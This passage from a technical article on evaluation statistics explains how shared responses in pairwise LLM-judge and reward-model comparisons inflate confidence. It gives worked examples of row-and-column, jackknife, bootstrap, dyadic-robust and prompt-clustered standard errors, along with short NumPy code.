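The naive standard error is 0.5/√2,500 = 0.010, or 1.0 percentage point. The true variance is 1 + 49/3 + 49/3 = 33.7 times the naive variance, so the true standard error is √33.7 = 5.8 times as large, or 5.8 percentage points. A nominal 95% interval extends 1.96 naive standard errors in each direction, which is 0.34 true standard errors. Under a normal approximation, the interval therefore contains the true win rate in about 26% of evaluations.

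In the other 74%, the interval excludes 50%, so the evaluator reports a significant difference between two equally good models. Suppose A wins 56% of the comparisons. The naive interval runs from 54.1% to 57.9%. The result is six naive standard errors above 50% but only one true standard error above it, so two equally good models would produce a gap at least this large in about 30% of evaluations.

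Changing the interval formula does not help if the sample size is still the number of comparisons. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends the *Wilson interval* for win rates because it has better coverage when the rate is close to 0 or 1. With 1,250 wins in 2,500 comparisons, both it and the ordinary interval are ±1.96 percentage points. Hoeffding's inequality with n = 2,500 gives a margin of ±2.7 points, which would cover the true win rate only about 36% of the time.

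The 2,500 comparisons are as informative as 74 independent ones, which is still more than the 50 the evaluator could make without reusing any response.

### Why more responses make coverage worse

Doubling the number of responses from each model quadruples the number of comparisons, which halves the naive standard error. The true standard error shrinks only by a factor of about √2, because most of the variance comes from the responses. As responses are added, the naive interval therefore contains the true value less often, even though the score becomes more precise.

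The table below shows this for two equally good models and an error-free judge. Standard errors are in percentage points, and coverage uses the normal approximation.

| Responses per model | Comparisons | Naive standard error | True standard error | Coverage of a nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 5.0 | 13.2 | 54% |
| 50 | 2,500 | 1.0 | 5.8 | 26% |
| 200 | 40,000 | 0.25 | 2.9 | 13% |
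| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.05 | 1.3 | 6% |

Huang calculated exact coverage for a single pool, using the earlier example of binary records that either match or differ. Naive intervals contained the true value 30.7% of the time with 40 records (780 pairs), 22.0% with 80 and 15.7% with 160 (12,720 pairs). The sharing correlation in this example is 9/34. With that value, the variance ratio and the normal approximation together give coverage of 33%, 24% and 17%, close to the exact results.

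Huang also replaced the shared records with independent pairs, keeping the target, the number of pairs and the interval formula the same. Coverage was then 95.0% to 95.1% at all three sizes. The low coverage therefore comes from sharing records rather than from the binary kernel or the simple interval formula.

### An ordering of 100 items with no signal

Suppose a judge ranks 100 items that also have a gold ordering, and its ranking is unrelated to the gold one. The score is the share of the 4,950 pairs on which the two orderings agree, and its expected value is one half.

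To find the sharing correlation ρ, let x be an item's percentile in the gold ordering and y its percentile in the judge's ordering. Both orderings place a random other item on the same side of this item with probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Subtracting 1/2 gives the projection, 2(x − ½)(y − ½). Because x and y are independent and each has variance 1/12, the projection has variance 4 × 1/12 × 1/12 = 1/36. A single comparison has variance 1/4, so ρ = (1/36)/(1/4) = 1/9.

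This is smaller than the 1/3 in the win-rate example because an item in the middle of either ordering has a projection of zero. Only items far from the middle in both orderings influence many comparisons in the same direction.

The true variance is 1 + 2 × 98/9 = 22.8 times the naive variance, which treats pairs as independent. The naive standard error is 0.7 percentage points and the true one is 3.4, so a nominal 95% interval based on the naive standard error contains the true value about 32% of the time. If the judge agrees with the gold ordering on 54% of pairs, the result is 5.6 standard errors above chance by the naive calculation. It is actually 1.2 standard errors above chance, which is weak evidence that the judge does better than guessing.

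Sharing correlations can be much lower in real data. Huang computed intervals for the share of pairs of SWE-bench Verified entries that are within five percentage points of each other. The four intervals that allow for shared entries were 2.35 to 2.86 times as wide as the naive one. These widths correspond to a sharing correlation of only about 0.02 to 0.03, which has a large effect because each of the 134 entries belongs to 133 pairs. Huang presents the comparison as a sensitivity analysis, since leaderboard entries are not a random sample from a known population.

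### When the naive error bar is right

The naive standard error is correct if every response belongs to only one pair, as in reward-model benchmarks with one preferred and one rejected response per prompt.

The naive standard error is also correct for a full table if the judge flips a fair coin for each verdict. Every response then has the same chance of winning, so the projections and the sharing correlations are zero. An overall win rate near 50% is consistent with both this judge and an error-free judge of two equally good models, but the spread of win rates across individual responses distinguishes them. With 50 opponents per response, the standard deviation of these win rates is about 7 percentage points under coin flips and about 29 under the error-free judge.

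Projections can be zero even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose each model writes in one of three styles with equal probability, and the judge prefers the first style to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Two responses in the same style tie. Every response is then equally likely to win, tie or lose against a random opponent, so the projections are zero and the naive variance is exactly right. The usual factor of 1.96 may still be wrong, because the limiting distribution is generally not normal when the projections are zero.

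The naive standard error can be unreliable even when the sharing correlations are small. With 50 responses per model, the true standard error is within 10% of the naive one only if ρ_A + ρ_B is below about 0.004.

### How published evaluations treat their pairs

Researchers who study pairs of countries have the same problem, since the pairs France–Germany and France–Italy both involve France. *Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* (2013) notes that many analyses in the social sciences ignore this dependence. According to *Dyadic Clustering in International Relations* (2021), the most common approach accounts for correlation only among repeated observations of the same pair. An evaluator makes the equivalent mistake by averaging repeated verdicts on each pair of responses and then treating the pairs as independent.

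Huang's paper does not establish how often published evaluations of AI agents make this mistake, or whether correcting it would change their conclusions. The examples below show a range of practices but not how common each one is.

Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, tested whether AI reviewers write more comments on weak research papers than on strong ones. For each of four measures of quality, they paired every low-quality paper with every high-quality one and counted how often the low-quality paper received more comments, with half credit for ties. Because each paper appears in many pairs, they resampled papers instead of pairs, and they warn that an interval based on independent pairs "would overstate precision".

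Their results allow a direct check of the variance ratio. The table compares their intervals for one model, Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, with naive intervals calculated from the same accuracies. The last column gives the expected ratio of widths if both sharing correlations are 1/3.

| Papers per group | Pairs | Accuracy | Interval from resampled papers | Naive interval | Ratio of widths | Expected ratio |
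|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 400 | 0.61 | 0.48 to 0.74 | 0.56 to 0.66 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| 30 | 3,600 | 0.62 | 0.54 to 0.69 | 0.60 to 0.64 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

With ten papers per group, the interval that treats pairs as independent excludes chance accuracy of 0.50, but the interval from resampled papers includes it. The best system in the study used GPT-5.5 and had an accuracy of 0.83 on the 400 pairs. Resampling papers gives an interval from 0.73 to 0.91 for this system, while treating the pairs as independent would give 0.79 to 0.87.

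*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) tests whether models that produce their outputs in different ways share fewer wrong answers. Each model appears in 37 of the 703 pairs, so the study resamples models rather than pairs. *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) tests a method for identifying which model a suspect model derives from. The same models recur in its 411 pair scores, so it resamples the suspects and, as a more conservative check, whole model families.

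*Deep Value Benchmark* (2025) reports how often two language models choose the same answer, with and without an adjustment for pairs that share a model. Models from the same developer agreed on 76.8% of questions and models from different developers on 72.2%, with p < 0.001 in an unadjusted chi-square test. A regression that allowed each model its own general level of agreement reduced the difference from 4.6 to 3.6 percentage points, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.8. The difference was still significant, but the evidence for it was much weaker (p = 0.04).

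*Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether reward models can pick the response that suits a particular user. It reports Wilson intervals based on 767 to 1,074 pairs per subject area. The benchmark has 2,830 pairs made from 5,660 responses, with one question per user. No response appears twice, so shared responses do not make these intervals too narrow.

By contrast, *RMGAP* (2026) has one preferred and three rejected responses for each prompt. If an evaluator counts all three pairs, they share the preferred response, and the variance ratio is 1 + 2ρ. With ρ = 1/3, the true standard error is 29% larger than the naive one.

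*Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable* (Li, 2026) measures how often a language model assigns a higher score to the preferred response in a pair. Li explicitly assumes that the pairs are independent and uses Hoeffding's inequality to show that 738 pairs are enough for an error below 0.05 with 95% confidence. For 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a reward-model benchmark, the inequality gives a margin of error of 0.019, while resampling the pairs gives 0.012 to 0.013.

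The naive formula gives nearly the same margins as Li's resampling. Li resamples individual pairs, which also treats them as independent, so the agreement is not evidence that they are. Li's intervals are appropriate if no prompt or response appears in more than one pair. We would need to count the repeats before concluding that the intervals are too narrow.

**Variance from the judge only.** In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) had judges compare six answers to each of 650 questions. Each answer appears in five of its question's 15 pairs, and the judge sees each pair in both orders. One of their scores is the share of pairs on which the judge's two verdicts are inconsistent.

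Feng and colleagues bound the variance of this score by assuming that each of the 30 judgments per question differs from the judge's usual verdict with probability at most 0.03, independently of the others. The variance is then at most 0.0075 per question and 0.0000115 for the average over 650 questions, or a standard error of at most 0.34 percentage points. Ten repeated runs with each of two judges produced smaller variances.

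Sharing answers does not invalidate this bound. When the texts are fixed, separate calls to a judge can be independent even if they involve the same answer. However, the bound describes only how much the score would change if the same judge evaluated the same texts again. It excludes variation between questions and between the answers a model might have given. If the score's standard deviation across questions were 20 percentage points, the standard error for new questions would be 0.8 points, more than twice the bound.

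## How is the standard error computed from a table of verdicts?

The exact variance formula contains two unknowns, σ²₁₀ and σ²₀₁, which are easy to estimate from a full table of verdicts. The mean of row i is the share of B's responses that xᵢ beat, and estimates θ + a(xᵢ). The mean of column j estimates θ + b(yⱼ). The spread of the row means therefore estimates σ²₁₀, and the spread of the column means estimates σ²₀₁.

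### Row means and column means

The calculation takes three steps.

1. Average each row and each column of the table.
2. Compute the sample variance of the n₁ row means, s²_row, with n₁ − 1 in the denominator, and the sample variance of the n₂ column means, s²_col, with n₂ − 1 in the denominator.
3. Divide each variance by its number of responses, add the two results and take the square root:

**standard error = √(s²_row/n₁ + s²_col/n₂)**

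In 1960, the statistician Pranab Kumar Sen proposed estimating the variance of a U-statistic from such averages. DeLong and colleagues applied the method to ROC curves in 1988, and *A Generalized Empirical Likelihood Approach for Two-Group Comparisons Given a U-Statistic Constraint* (2015) describes their work as extending Sen's variance estimate to several correlated scores. *The nonparametric Behrens-Fisher problem in small samples* (2022) gives DeLong's estimator in the form above.

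A table with four responses per model is small enough to work by hand. The last column and the last row hold the means.

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| **x₂** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| **x₃** | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| **x₄** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 |
| **Column mean** | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.5625 |

Model A wins 9 of the 16 comparisons, so its win rate is 0.5625. The squared deviations of the row means from 0.5625 add up to 0.547, and dividing by 3 gives s²_row = 0.182. For the column means, the sum is 0.172, so s²_col = 0.057. The variance of the win rate is then 0.182/4 + 0.057/4 = 0.060, and the standard error is 0.245. The naive formula gives √(0.5625 × 0.4375/16) = 0.124, about half as large.

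About three quarters of the estimated variance comes from A's responses, which range from one that wins every comparison to one that loses every comparison. Additional responses would therefore reduce the standard error most if they came from A.

Some evaluations compare a new model with a fixed set of stored baseline responses. If the claim is only about those stored responses, B's responses are not a random sample, so the column term is omitted. The row means are then independent observations, and the standard error is √(0.182/4) = 0.213. This measures how much the win rate would vary with new responses from A against the same four responses from B.

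When verdicts come from reward scores, the evaluator can compute the row totals from ranks without building the table. *An unbiased rank-based estimator of the Mann-Whitney variance* (Brunner and Konietschke, 2024) uses this method. The number of B's responses that score below xᵢ is the rank of xᵢ among all responses minus its rank among A's responses. For 1,000 responses per model, sorting the scores replaces a million comparisons.

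**A single pool.** Mean similarity and other one-sample averages need a slightly different formula, because each response appears in both the rows and the columns. Let qᵢ be the mean of the n − 1 comparisons that include response i, and let s be the standard deviation of the qᵢ. The standard error is

2s(n − 1)/((n − 2)√n)

The factor 2 comes from the leading term 4σ²₁/n of the exact variance. The ratio (n − 1)/(n − 2) is needed because every qᵢ contains comparisons with the other responses, which pulls the qᵢ towards one another. If 50 responses to one prompt have mean similarities with a standard deviation of 0.05, the standard error of the overall mean is 0.014.

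### Why this estimate errs on the large side

A row mean is not exactly θ + a(xᵢ). It also contains the average of the b(yⱼ), which is the same for every row and cancels from the variance, and the average of the n₂ interaction components in row i, which does not cancel. On average, then,

E[s²_row] = σ²₁₀ + Var(c)/n₂

E[s²_col] = σ²₀₁ + Var(c)/n₁

If we divide the first line by n₁ and the second by n₂, their sum is σ²₁₀/n₁ + σ²₀₁/n₂ + 2·Var(c)/(n₁n₂). The exact variance includes the interaction term Var(c)/(n₁n₂) only once, so the estimate is too large by that amount on average.

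The excess is usually small. For two equally good models and an error-free judge, the standard error is about 0.5% too large with 50 responses per model and 2.4% too large with ten. The worst case is a judge that picks winners at random, where the interaction is the only source of variance. The estimated variance is then twice the true variance on average, so the standard error is roughly 41% too large.

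Brunner and Konietschke derive the same bias. Their expression is the variance of a single verdict minus the two projection variances, all divided by n₁n₂. By the Hoeffding decomposition, that difference is the interaction variance, so the bias cannot be negative, although they conclude that it can have either sign, depending on ties.

Substituting s²_row and s²_col into the exact variance formula makes the bias worse. Perme and Manevski proposed this substitution in 2019 and called the result exact. The formula is exact for the true projection variances, but s²_row and s²_col each already contain some interaction, so the result includes the interaction about three times. For scores on a five-point scale, Brunner and Konietschke found that this estimate could be about 30% too large with ten observations per group and about 2% too large with 100.

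### An unbiased estimate from disjoint comparisons

The variance of U equals E[U²] − θ², so U² minus an unbiased estimate of θ² is an unbiased estimate of the variance. Two comparisons that share no response are independent, so the product of their verdicts is an unbiased estimate of θ².

1. For every two comparisons that share no response, multiply the two verdicts.
2. Average the products.
3. Subtract this average from U².

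In the 4 × 4 table, each comparison shares no response with nine others, so there are 144 ordered pairs. Both verdicts are wins in 38 of these pairs, so the average product is 38/144 = 0.264. Subtracting this from the squared win rate, 0.5625² = 0.316, gives a variance of 0.0525 and a standard error of 0.229.

*Properties of the Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood ROC Model* (2013) gives a quicker way to compute the same number, treating the table as a two-way analysis of variance with one observation per cell. Each cell's residual is its verdict minus the row mean and the column mean, plus U. These residuals estimate the interaction components. Their squares add up to 1.0625, and dividing by (n₁ − 1)(n₂ − 1) = 9 gives an estimated interaction variance of 0.118. The row-and-column estimate includes 0.118/16 = 0.0074 one time too many, and subtracting it from 0.0599 again gives 0.0525.

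This estimator is a difference, so it can give a negative variance. Suppose x₁ beats y₁ but loses to y₂, while x₂ loses to y₁ but beats y₂. The win rate is 1/2, so U² is 1/4. The four comparisons form two disjoint pairs, one with two wins and one with two losses, so the average product is 1/2 and the estimated variance is −1/4. The row-and-column method also does poorly here, giving a standard error of zero because all row and column means equal 1/2.

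The preferences in this example are circular: x₁ beats y₁, y₁ beats x₂, x₂ beats y₂ and y₂ beats x₁. A reward model cannot produce such a table, because it gives each response a single score and prefers the higher one. Brunner and Konietschke prove that the unbiased estimate is never negative when the verdicts come from scores, with or without ties. Their proof settled a doubt that the statistician Shirahata raised in 1993 about an equivalent formula for data without ties. They trace the estimator to a 1975 paper by Bamber that few later authors used.

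Brunner and Konietschke recommend this estimator over DeLong's because it had the smallest mean squared error in most of their simulations with ten observations per group. That is good advice for a reward model and small samples. For a language-model judge, whose preferences can be circular, the row-and-column estimate is the safer default because it is never negative and its bias makes the interval wider. With 50 responses per model, the choice makes little difference.

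### Leaving out one response at a time

The *delete-one jackknife* measures how much the score changes when one response is left out. *Bias, Consistency, and Alternative Perspectives of the Infinitesimal Jackknife* (Peng, Mentch and Stefanski, 2021) gives the formula for one sample. With two models, the evaluator applies the formula to each model's responses and adds the results.

1. Delete row i, recompute the win rate from the remaining rows, and repeat for every row.
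2. Add up the squared deviations of these n₁ win rates from their mean, and multiply the sum by (n₁ − 1)/n₁.
3. Do the same with the columns, using n₂.
4. Add the two numbers and take the square root.

In the example, deleting x₁ lowers the win rate to 5/12 and deleting x₄ raises it to 9/12. Deleting each of the four rows in turn gives a variance of 0.0456, and doing the same with the columns gives 0.0143. These are exactly the two terms of the row-and-column method. The jackknife and the row-and-column method agree for every full table because deleting row i changes the win rate by (U − rᵢ)/(n₁ − 1), where rᵢ is the row's mean. The single-pool formula above is also equivalent to the jackknife.

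The jackknife therefore shares the upward bias from the interaction. Its advantage is that it needs no metric-specific algebra and no new judge calls, and it works equally well for kernels that take three or more responses. Juergens (2025), in *Jackknife Variance Estimation for Hájek-Dominated Generalized U-Statistics*, shows that the jackknife is consistent when the first-order projection dominates the variance and the squared projections obey a law of large numbers. The second condition holds almost automatically for a fixed kernel. If the first fails, the interaction is a substantial part of the variance, and the jackknife standard error stays too large even in big samples.

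Deleting one *verdict* at a time treats the verdicts as independent, so it reproduces the naive standard error up to a factor close to 1.

### Resampling responses with the bootstrap

The *bootstrap* imitates a repetition of the evaluation by drawing a new sample from the observed one.

1. Draw n₁ of A's responses with replacement, and separately draw n₂ of B's responses with replacement.
2. Look up the verdict for every pair of drawn responses in the original table and average them.
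3. Repeat a few thousand times. The standard deviation of the averages is the standard error.

Drawing with replacement means some responses appear more than once and others not at all. If x₁ comes up twice, its row enters the average twice. If y₂ also comes up twice, the verdict on x₁ and y₂ enters four times. This is intended because a new sample from A might well contain two responses of the same quality as x₁, and the judge would compare both with every response from B.

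Bootstrapping a single pool needs more care, because a sample can include two copies of the same response, which would form a pair that doesn't exist in the original data. The cosine similarity of a text with itself is 1, and a judge's verdict on two identical texts is meaningless. In a bootstrap sample of n responses, any two draws are the same response with probability 1/n. With 50 responses and a mean similarity of 0.70, keeping the self-pairs would raise the average bootstrap score to 0.706. The evaluator should leave them out and average over the pairs of different responses, weighting each pair by how often it occurs in the sample.

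For a full two-model table, we can calculate the result of infinitely many bootstrap repetitions directly. The bootstrap treats the observed responses as the whole population, so the exact variance formula applies with sums of squares divided by n₁ and n₂ instead of n₁ − 1 and n₂ − 1. For the 4 × 4 table, this gives a standard error of 0.222. The larger divisors shrink the parts of the variance that come from the responses, by a quarter in this table, while repeated copies of single verdicts cause the interaction to be counted about three times. If the two models are equally good and the judge makes no errors, these effects almost cancel, and the average bootstrap variance is within 2% of the true variance at ten responses per model. If the judge flips a coin, they don't cancel, and in large tables the bootstrap variance is three times the true variance.

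Resampling the 16 verdicts would reproduce the naive standard error of 0.124. Resampling the rows while keeping the columns fixed measures only the variation in A's responses.

A good standard error does not guarantee a good bootstrap interval. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) tested many interval methods in simulations and advises against most bootstrap intervals below 100 items. In one example with 20 test items per draw, a common interval, from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the bootstrap scores, contained the true difference between two prompts in 88% of draws, and a bias-corrected version contained it in 82%. These simulations used independent items, not tables of pairs, but the bootstrap here resamples responses, so 50 responses per model are probably still a small sample even though they fill 2,500 cells.

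### The same counting in econometrics

Economists call a pair of units, such as two countries or two people, a *dyad*. Their standard errors for dyadic data rest on the counting argument from the derivation of Var(U). Fafchamps and Gubert introduced the *dyadic-robust* estimator in 2007. *Inference with Dyadic Data* (2015) explains that it assumes dyads without a shared unit are uncorrelated and allows any correlation between dyads that share one. The estimator subtracts the mean from every observation, multiplies the deviations for every two dyads that share a unit, and adds up the products.

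*Cluster-Robust Variance Estimation for Dyadic Data* shows that the sum splits into simpler robust variances that ordinary software can compute. For a table of two models' responses there are three:

- the variance with verdicts grouped by A's response, 0.0342 in the example;
- the variance with verdicts grouped by B's response, 0.0107;
- the naive variance, 0.0154, which the evaluator subtracts because each verdict shares both of its responses with itself and so entered both groupings.

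The estimated variance is 0.0295, which gives a standard error of 0.172. This is well below the other estimates because there are only four responses per model and this version does not correct for small samples. With 50 responses per model, two equally good models and an error-free judge, this version's estimate is about 2% too small on average.

The table compares the estimators on the 4 × 4 example. The last column shows how many times each estimator's expected value includes the interaction term when both samples are large; the correct number is one.

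| Method | Standard error | Copies of the interaction term |
|---|---|---|
| Row and column means | 0.245 | 2 |
| Delete-one jackknife | 0.245 | 2 |
| Disjoint comparisons | 0.229 | 1 |
| Bootstrap of responses | 0.222 | 3 |
| Dyadic-robust, uncorrected | 0.172 | 1 |

*Inference with Dyadic Data* also reports that many studies state the dyadic assumption but then mistakenly compute two-way clustered standard errors, which group observations by the first unit in the pair and by the second. This is harmless when comparing two models, because A's responses are always in the first position. In a single pool, the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 3) share response 2 in different positions, so neither grouping catches the overlap. If the data list each pair once, with the lower number first, two-way clustering finds only two thirds of the overlaps. When most of the variance comes from the responses, the standard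 error is then about 18% too small.

In simulated data on 200 units, Graham (2019), in *Dyadic Regression*, found that nominal 95% intervals for three regression coefficients contained the true value 79%, 52% and 56% of the time when they ignored shared units, and 94% to 95% of the time when they allowed for them. In data on trade between 136 countries, allowing for shared countries roughly doubled the standard errors. Graham recommends keeping the terms that vanish in large samples, because they can be sizable in real data.

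An evaluator who suspects that the judge favours long answers can regress the verdicts on the difference in length and use dyadic-robust standard errors for the adjusted win rate. This approach also covers verdicts with random noise of their own, because the variance calculation assumes only that comparisons without a shared response are uncorrelated. *On the use of U-statistics for linear dyadic interaction models* (2023) points out that an average with such pair-level noise is not a U-statistic in the conventional sense.

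### Ties and missing verdicts

A tie enters the table as ½ and needs no special treatment in the row means, the column means, the jackknife or the bootstrap. Ties cause errors only in shortcut formulas for binary data. Those formulas may use the verdict in place of its square, which is correct for a win (1) or a loss (0) but not for a tie, because the square of ½ is ¼.

Brunner and Konietschke give an example where this matters. One group has the scores 1, 1, 2, 2, 3 and the other has 3, 4, 4, 4, 5, so the second group scores higher in 24 of the 25 comparisons and ties in the other. The correct unbiased variance is 0.0004. An older formula for data without ties, applied with average ranks for the tied scores, gives −0.000225.

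Verdicts go missing when a judge refuses to answer or returns something the evaluator's program cannot read. Let N be the number of verdicts present and U their average. The row means no longer have equal weight, so the calculation uses sums instead:

1. Subtract U from every verdict present, and add up the results in each row and in each column.
2. Square the row sums, add them, and multiply by n₁/(n₁ − 1). Do the same for the columns with n₂/(n₂ − 1).
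3. Add the two totals, divide by N² and take the square root.

For a full table, the jackknife is identical to the row-and-column method. It also works when verdicts are missing, since it only recomputes an average. If the verdict on x₂ and y₄ is missing from the example, A wins 9 of 15 comparisons, a win rate of 0.60, and the standard error rises from 0.245 to 0.260. Juergens proves that the jackknife remains consistent when each pair is present or absent at random, as long as every response still appears in many pairs.

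Missing verdicts are a bigger problem when they are not random. If the judge refuses mainly when A's response is poor, the average over the remaining verdicts overstates A's win rate, and the standard error does not measure this bias. A simple check is to count all missing verdicts as losses for A and then as wins, which gives the lowest and highest possible win rates. In the example these are 9/16 and 10/16. With 5% of verdicts missing, the range is 5 percentage points wide, similar to one standard error for 50 responses per model.

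### Win rates near 0 or 1

The ordinary interval for the 4 × 4 table, 0.5625 ± 1.96 × 0.245, runs from 0.08 to 1.04, but a win rate w can't exceed 1. The usual remedy is to compute the interval for the *logit*, ln(w/(1 − w)), which can take any value, and then convert its endpoints back to win rates. A small change in w changes the logit by 1/(w(1 − w)) times as much, so the standard error on the logit scale is the ordinary one divided by w(1 − w).

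In the example the logit is 0.251 and its standard error is 0.245/0.246 = 0.994. The interval from −1.70 to 2.20 on the logit scale corresponds to win rates from 0.15 to 0.90. The logit and ordinary intervals differ most near the ends of the scale. For a win rate of 0.95 with a standard error of 0.035, the ordinary interval is 0.88 to 1.02 and the logit interval is 0.82 to 0.99. The logit interval extends further towards the middle because the true win rate can be further below 0.95 than above it. Arawjo's simulations also favoured a logit interval for average scores on a bounded scale, with a quantile of the t distribution in place of 1.96 to allow for small samples.

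If A wins every comparison, the logit is undefined and all the estimators above give a standard error of zero. The evaluator can still compute a cautious interval, because the variance of a win rate is at most θ(1 − θ) divided by the smaller of n₁ and n₂, a bound that Brunner and Konietschke attribute to Birnbaum and Klose. This interval is a Wilson interval that treats the smaller number of responses as the number of independent comparisons. If A wins all 2,500 comparisons from 50 responses per model, the lower limit is 92.9%, compared with 99.8% for a Wilson interval with n = 2,500.

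### Comparing two judges or two reward models

When two judges evaluate the same table of responses, the errors in their estimates of model A's win rate are correlated, because an unusually strong sample from model A raises both estimates. Adding the two variances as if the judges had seen separate responses would overstate the uncertainty of the difference between the estimates.

To compare two judges, the evaluator subtracts the first judge's verdict from the second's on each pair. The average of these differences over all pairs is the difference in win rates. This average is a U-statistic whose kernel is the difference in verdicts, so the evaluator can compute its standard error from the table of differences in the same way as from a single judge's table.

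Let the first judge's verdicts be those in the 4 × 4 table, and let a second judge return the rows 1111, 1111, 1100 and 1000. The second win rate is 11/16 = 0.6875, higher by 0.125. The judges differ on two pairs, (x₂, y₄) and (x₄, y₁), so the table of differences has two ones and fourteen zeros:

| | y₁ | y₂ | y₃ | y₄ | Row mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **x₁** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x₂** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
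| **x₃** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **x₄** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Column mean** | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

The row means and the column means each have a sample variance of 0.0208, so the standard error of the difference is √(0.0208/4 + 0.0208/4) = 0.102. Treating the two win rates as independent would give 0.331, more than three times as large. Treating the 16 differences as independent would give 0.083, which is too small.

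DeLong and colleagues obtained the same variance by adding the two variances and subtracting twice the covariance. The estimated correlation between the two win rates in this example is 0.91, which explains the large gain from the direct comparison. For two reward models, the kernel is the difference between their half-credit verdicts on each pair of a preferred and a rejected response. Its average is the difference between their areas under the ROC curve. *A Generalized Empirical Likelihood Approach for Two-Group Comparisons Given a U-Statistic Constraint* uses this form to compare two correlated areas.

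Two judges can produce equal win rates and still disagree often, if their disagreements cancel. A confidence interval for the difference in win rates does not reveal this, so the evaluator should also report the share of pairs on which the judges disagree. When the judges disagree on only a few pairs, as here, the table of differences is almost all zeros and the normal approximation is poor.

### What current software supports

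Two recent Python packages for evaluation statistics take as input a table with one score per test item and model, rather than a table of pairwise verdicts. Arawjo's *evalstats* automatically chooses an interval and a test based on the data type and sample size. It leaves win rates to future work, but includes a Mann–Whitney test for two independent groups of scores, with a variance based on the first-order projection. The test is designed to combine human labels with a judge's scores. When the judge's scores get zero weight, its variance reduces to the row-and-column formula for the human scores. An evaluator can therefore use the test with one score per response, but not with pairwise verdicts alone.

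The other package is *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026). Its paper describes confidence intervals, paired tests, corrections for multiple comparisons, power calculations and a bootstrap that resamples whole clusters, such as repeated answers to one question. It describes no routine for pairs that share responses. The cluster bootstrap allows only one grouping at a time, so clustering by A's response would leave out the variation in B's responses, and vice versa.

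Entering every verdict as a separate item in either package gives the naive standard error. Entering the row means as item scores is better, but the resulting standard error applies only when the opponents are fixed.

The full calculation is short enough to write by hand. In Python, with the numerical library NumPy loaded as `np` and the verdicts in an array `H` that has one row for each of A's responses and one column for each of B's, it takes three lines:

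```
rows, cols = H.mean(axis=1), H.mean(axis=0)
variance = rows.var(ddof=1) / len(rows) + cols.var(ddof=1) / len(cols)
standard_error = np.sqrt(variance)
```

`ddof=1` sets the denominators to n₁ − 1 and n₂ − 1. The same code compares two judges if `H` is replaced with the difference between their arrays. The code assumes the table is full and all responses answer the same prompt.

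## What changes when pairs are formed within prompts?

Most evaluations compare responses only to the same prompt, and do so for hundreds of prompts. Suppose there are m prompts, with n₁ responses from model A and n₂ from model B to each. (Here m counts prompts; earlier it was the size of a group.) The judge compares all n₁n₂ pairs of responses to prompt p, and the average of these verdicts is a small U-statistic, U_p. The score is the mean of the prompt averages:

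U = (1/m) · Σ U_p

The same notation covers reward-model accuracy, with preferred responses in place of A's and rejected responses in place of B's.

### The nested variance formula

Each prompt p has its own target, θ_p, the probability that a random response from model A to that prompt beats a random response from model B. Model A might win 90% of comparisons on a coding prompt and 40% on a request for a poem. The overall target θ is the mean of θ_p over the population of prompts, and σ²_P is the variance of θ_p over the same population.

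1. With the prompt fixed, U_p is an ordinary two-sample U-statistic. Its variance is the sum from the Hoeffding decomposition, with one term for A's responses, one for B's and one for the interaction.
2. Across prompts, U_p also varies because θ_p does. By the law of total variance, the variance of U_p is σ²_P plus the average of the within-prompt variances.
3. If the prompts are independent draws, the variance of the mean of m prompt averages is the variance of one of them divided by m.

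The result is

**Var(U) = σ²_P/m + σ²₁₀/(m·n₁) + σ²₀₁/(m·n₂) + Var(c)/(m·n₁·n₂)**

where σ²₁₀, σ²₀₁ and Var(c) are now averages over prompts. More prompts reduce all four terms. More responses per prompt reduce only the last three, so the variance never falls below σ²_P/m.

Gong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning*, derive the variance when each of B prompts has a single pool of G responses: c₁/B + c₂/(BG) + c₃/(BG(G − 1)). Their statistic is a gradient for training language models, but it is also a mean of B U-statistics, each computed from one prompt's G responses.

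### One number per prompt

An evaluator who wants only an error bar can ignore the four terms. If the prompts are independent draws and each has the same numbers of responses, the prompt averages U₁, …, U_m are independent and have the same distribution. Their ordinary sample variance, s²_U, is therefore an unbiased estimate of the variance of one prompt average, which already includes all four sources. *Prompt clustering* uses this fact:

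**standard error = s_U/√m**

In Python, with the verdicts in an array `H` whose three dimensions are prompts, A's responses and B's responses, the calculation takes two lines:

```
u = H.mean(axis=(1, 2))
standard_error = u.std(ddof=1) / np.sqrt(len(u))
```

This estimate counts the interaction once, while the row-and-column method for a single table counts it twice. It also allows for any dependence among the responses to one prompt, including dependence between A's responses and B's.

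Suppose a reward model is 80% accurate on 200 prompts, each with three preferred and three rejected responses, for a total of 1,800 comparisons. The naive standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2/1,800), or 0.9 percentage points. If the nine verdicts on a prompt have an average correlation of 0.3, the true variance is 1 + 8 × 0.3 = 3.4 times the naive variance, and the standard error is 1.7 points. The 95% interval widens from 78.2%–81.8% to 76.6%–83.4%. Under a normal approximation, the narrower interval would contain the true accuracy only about 71% of the time.

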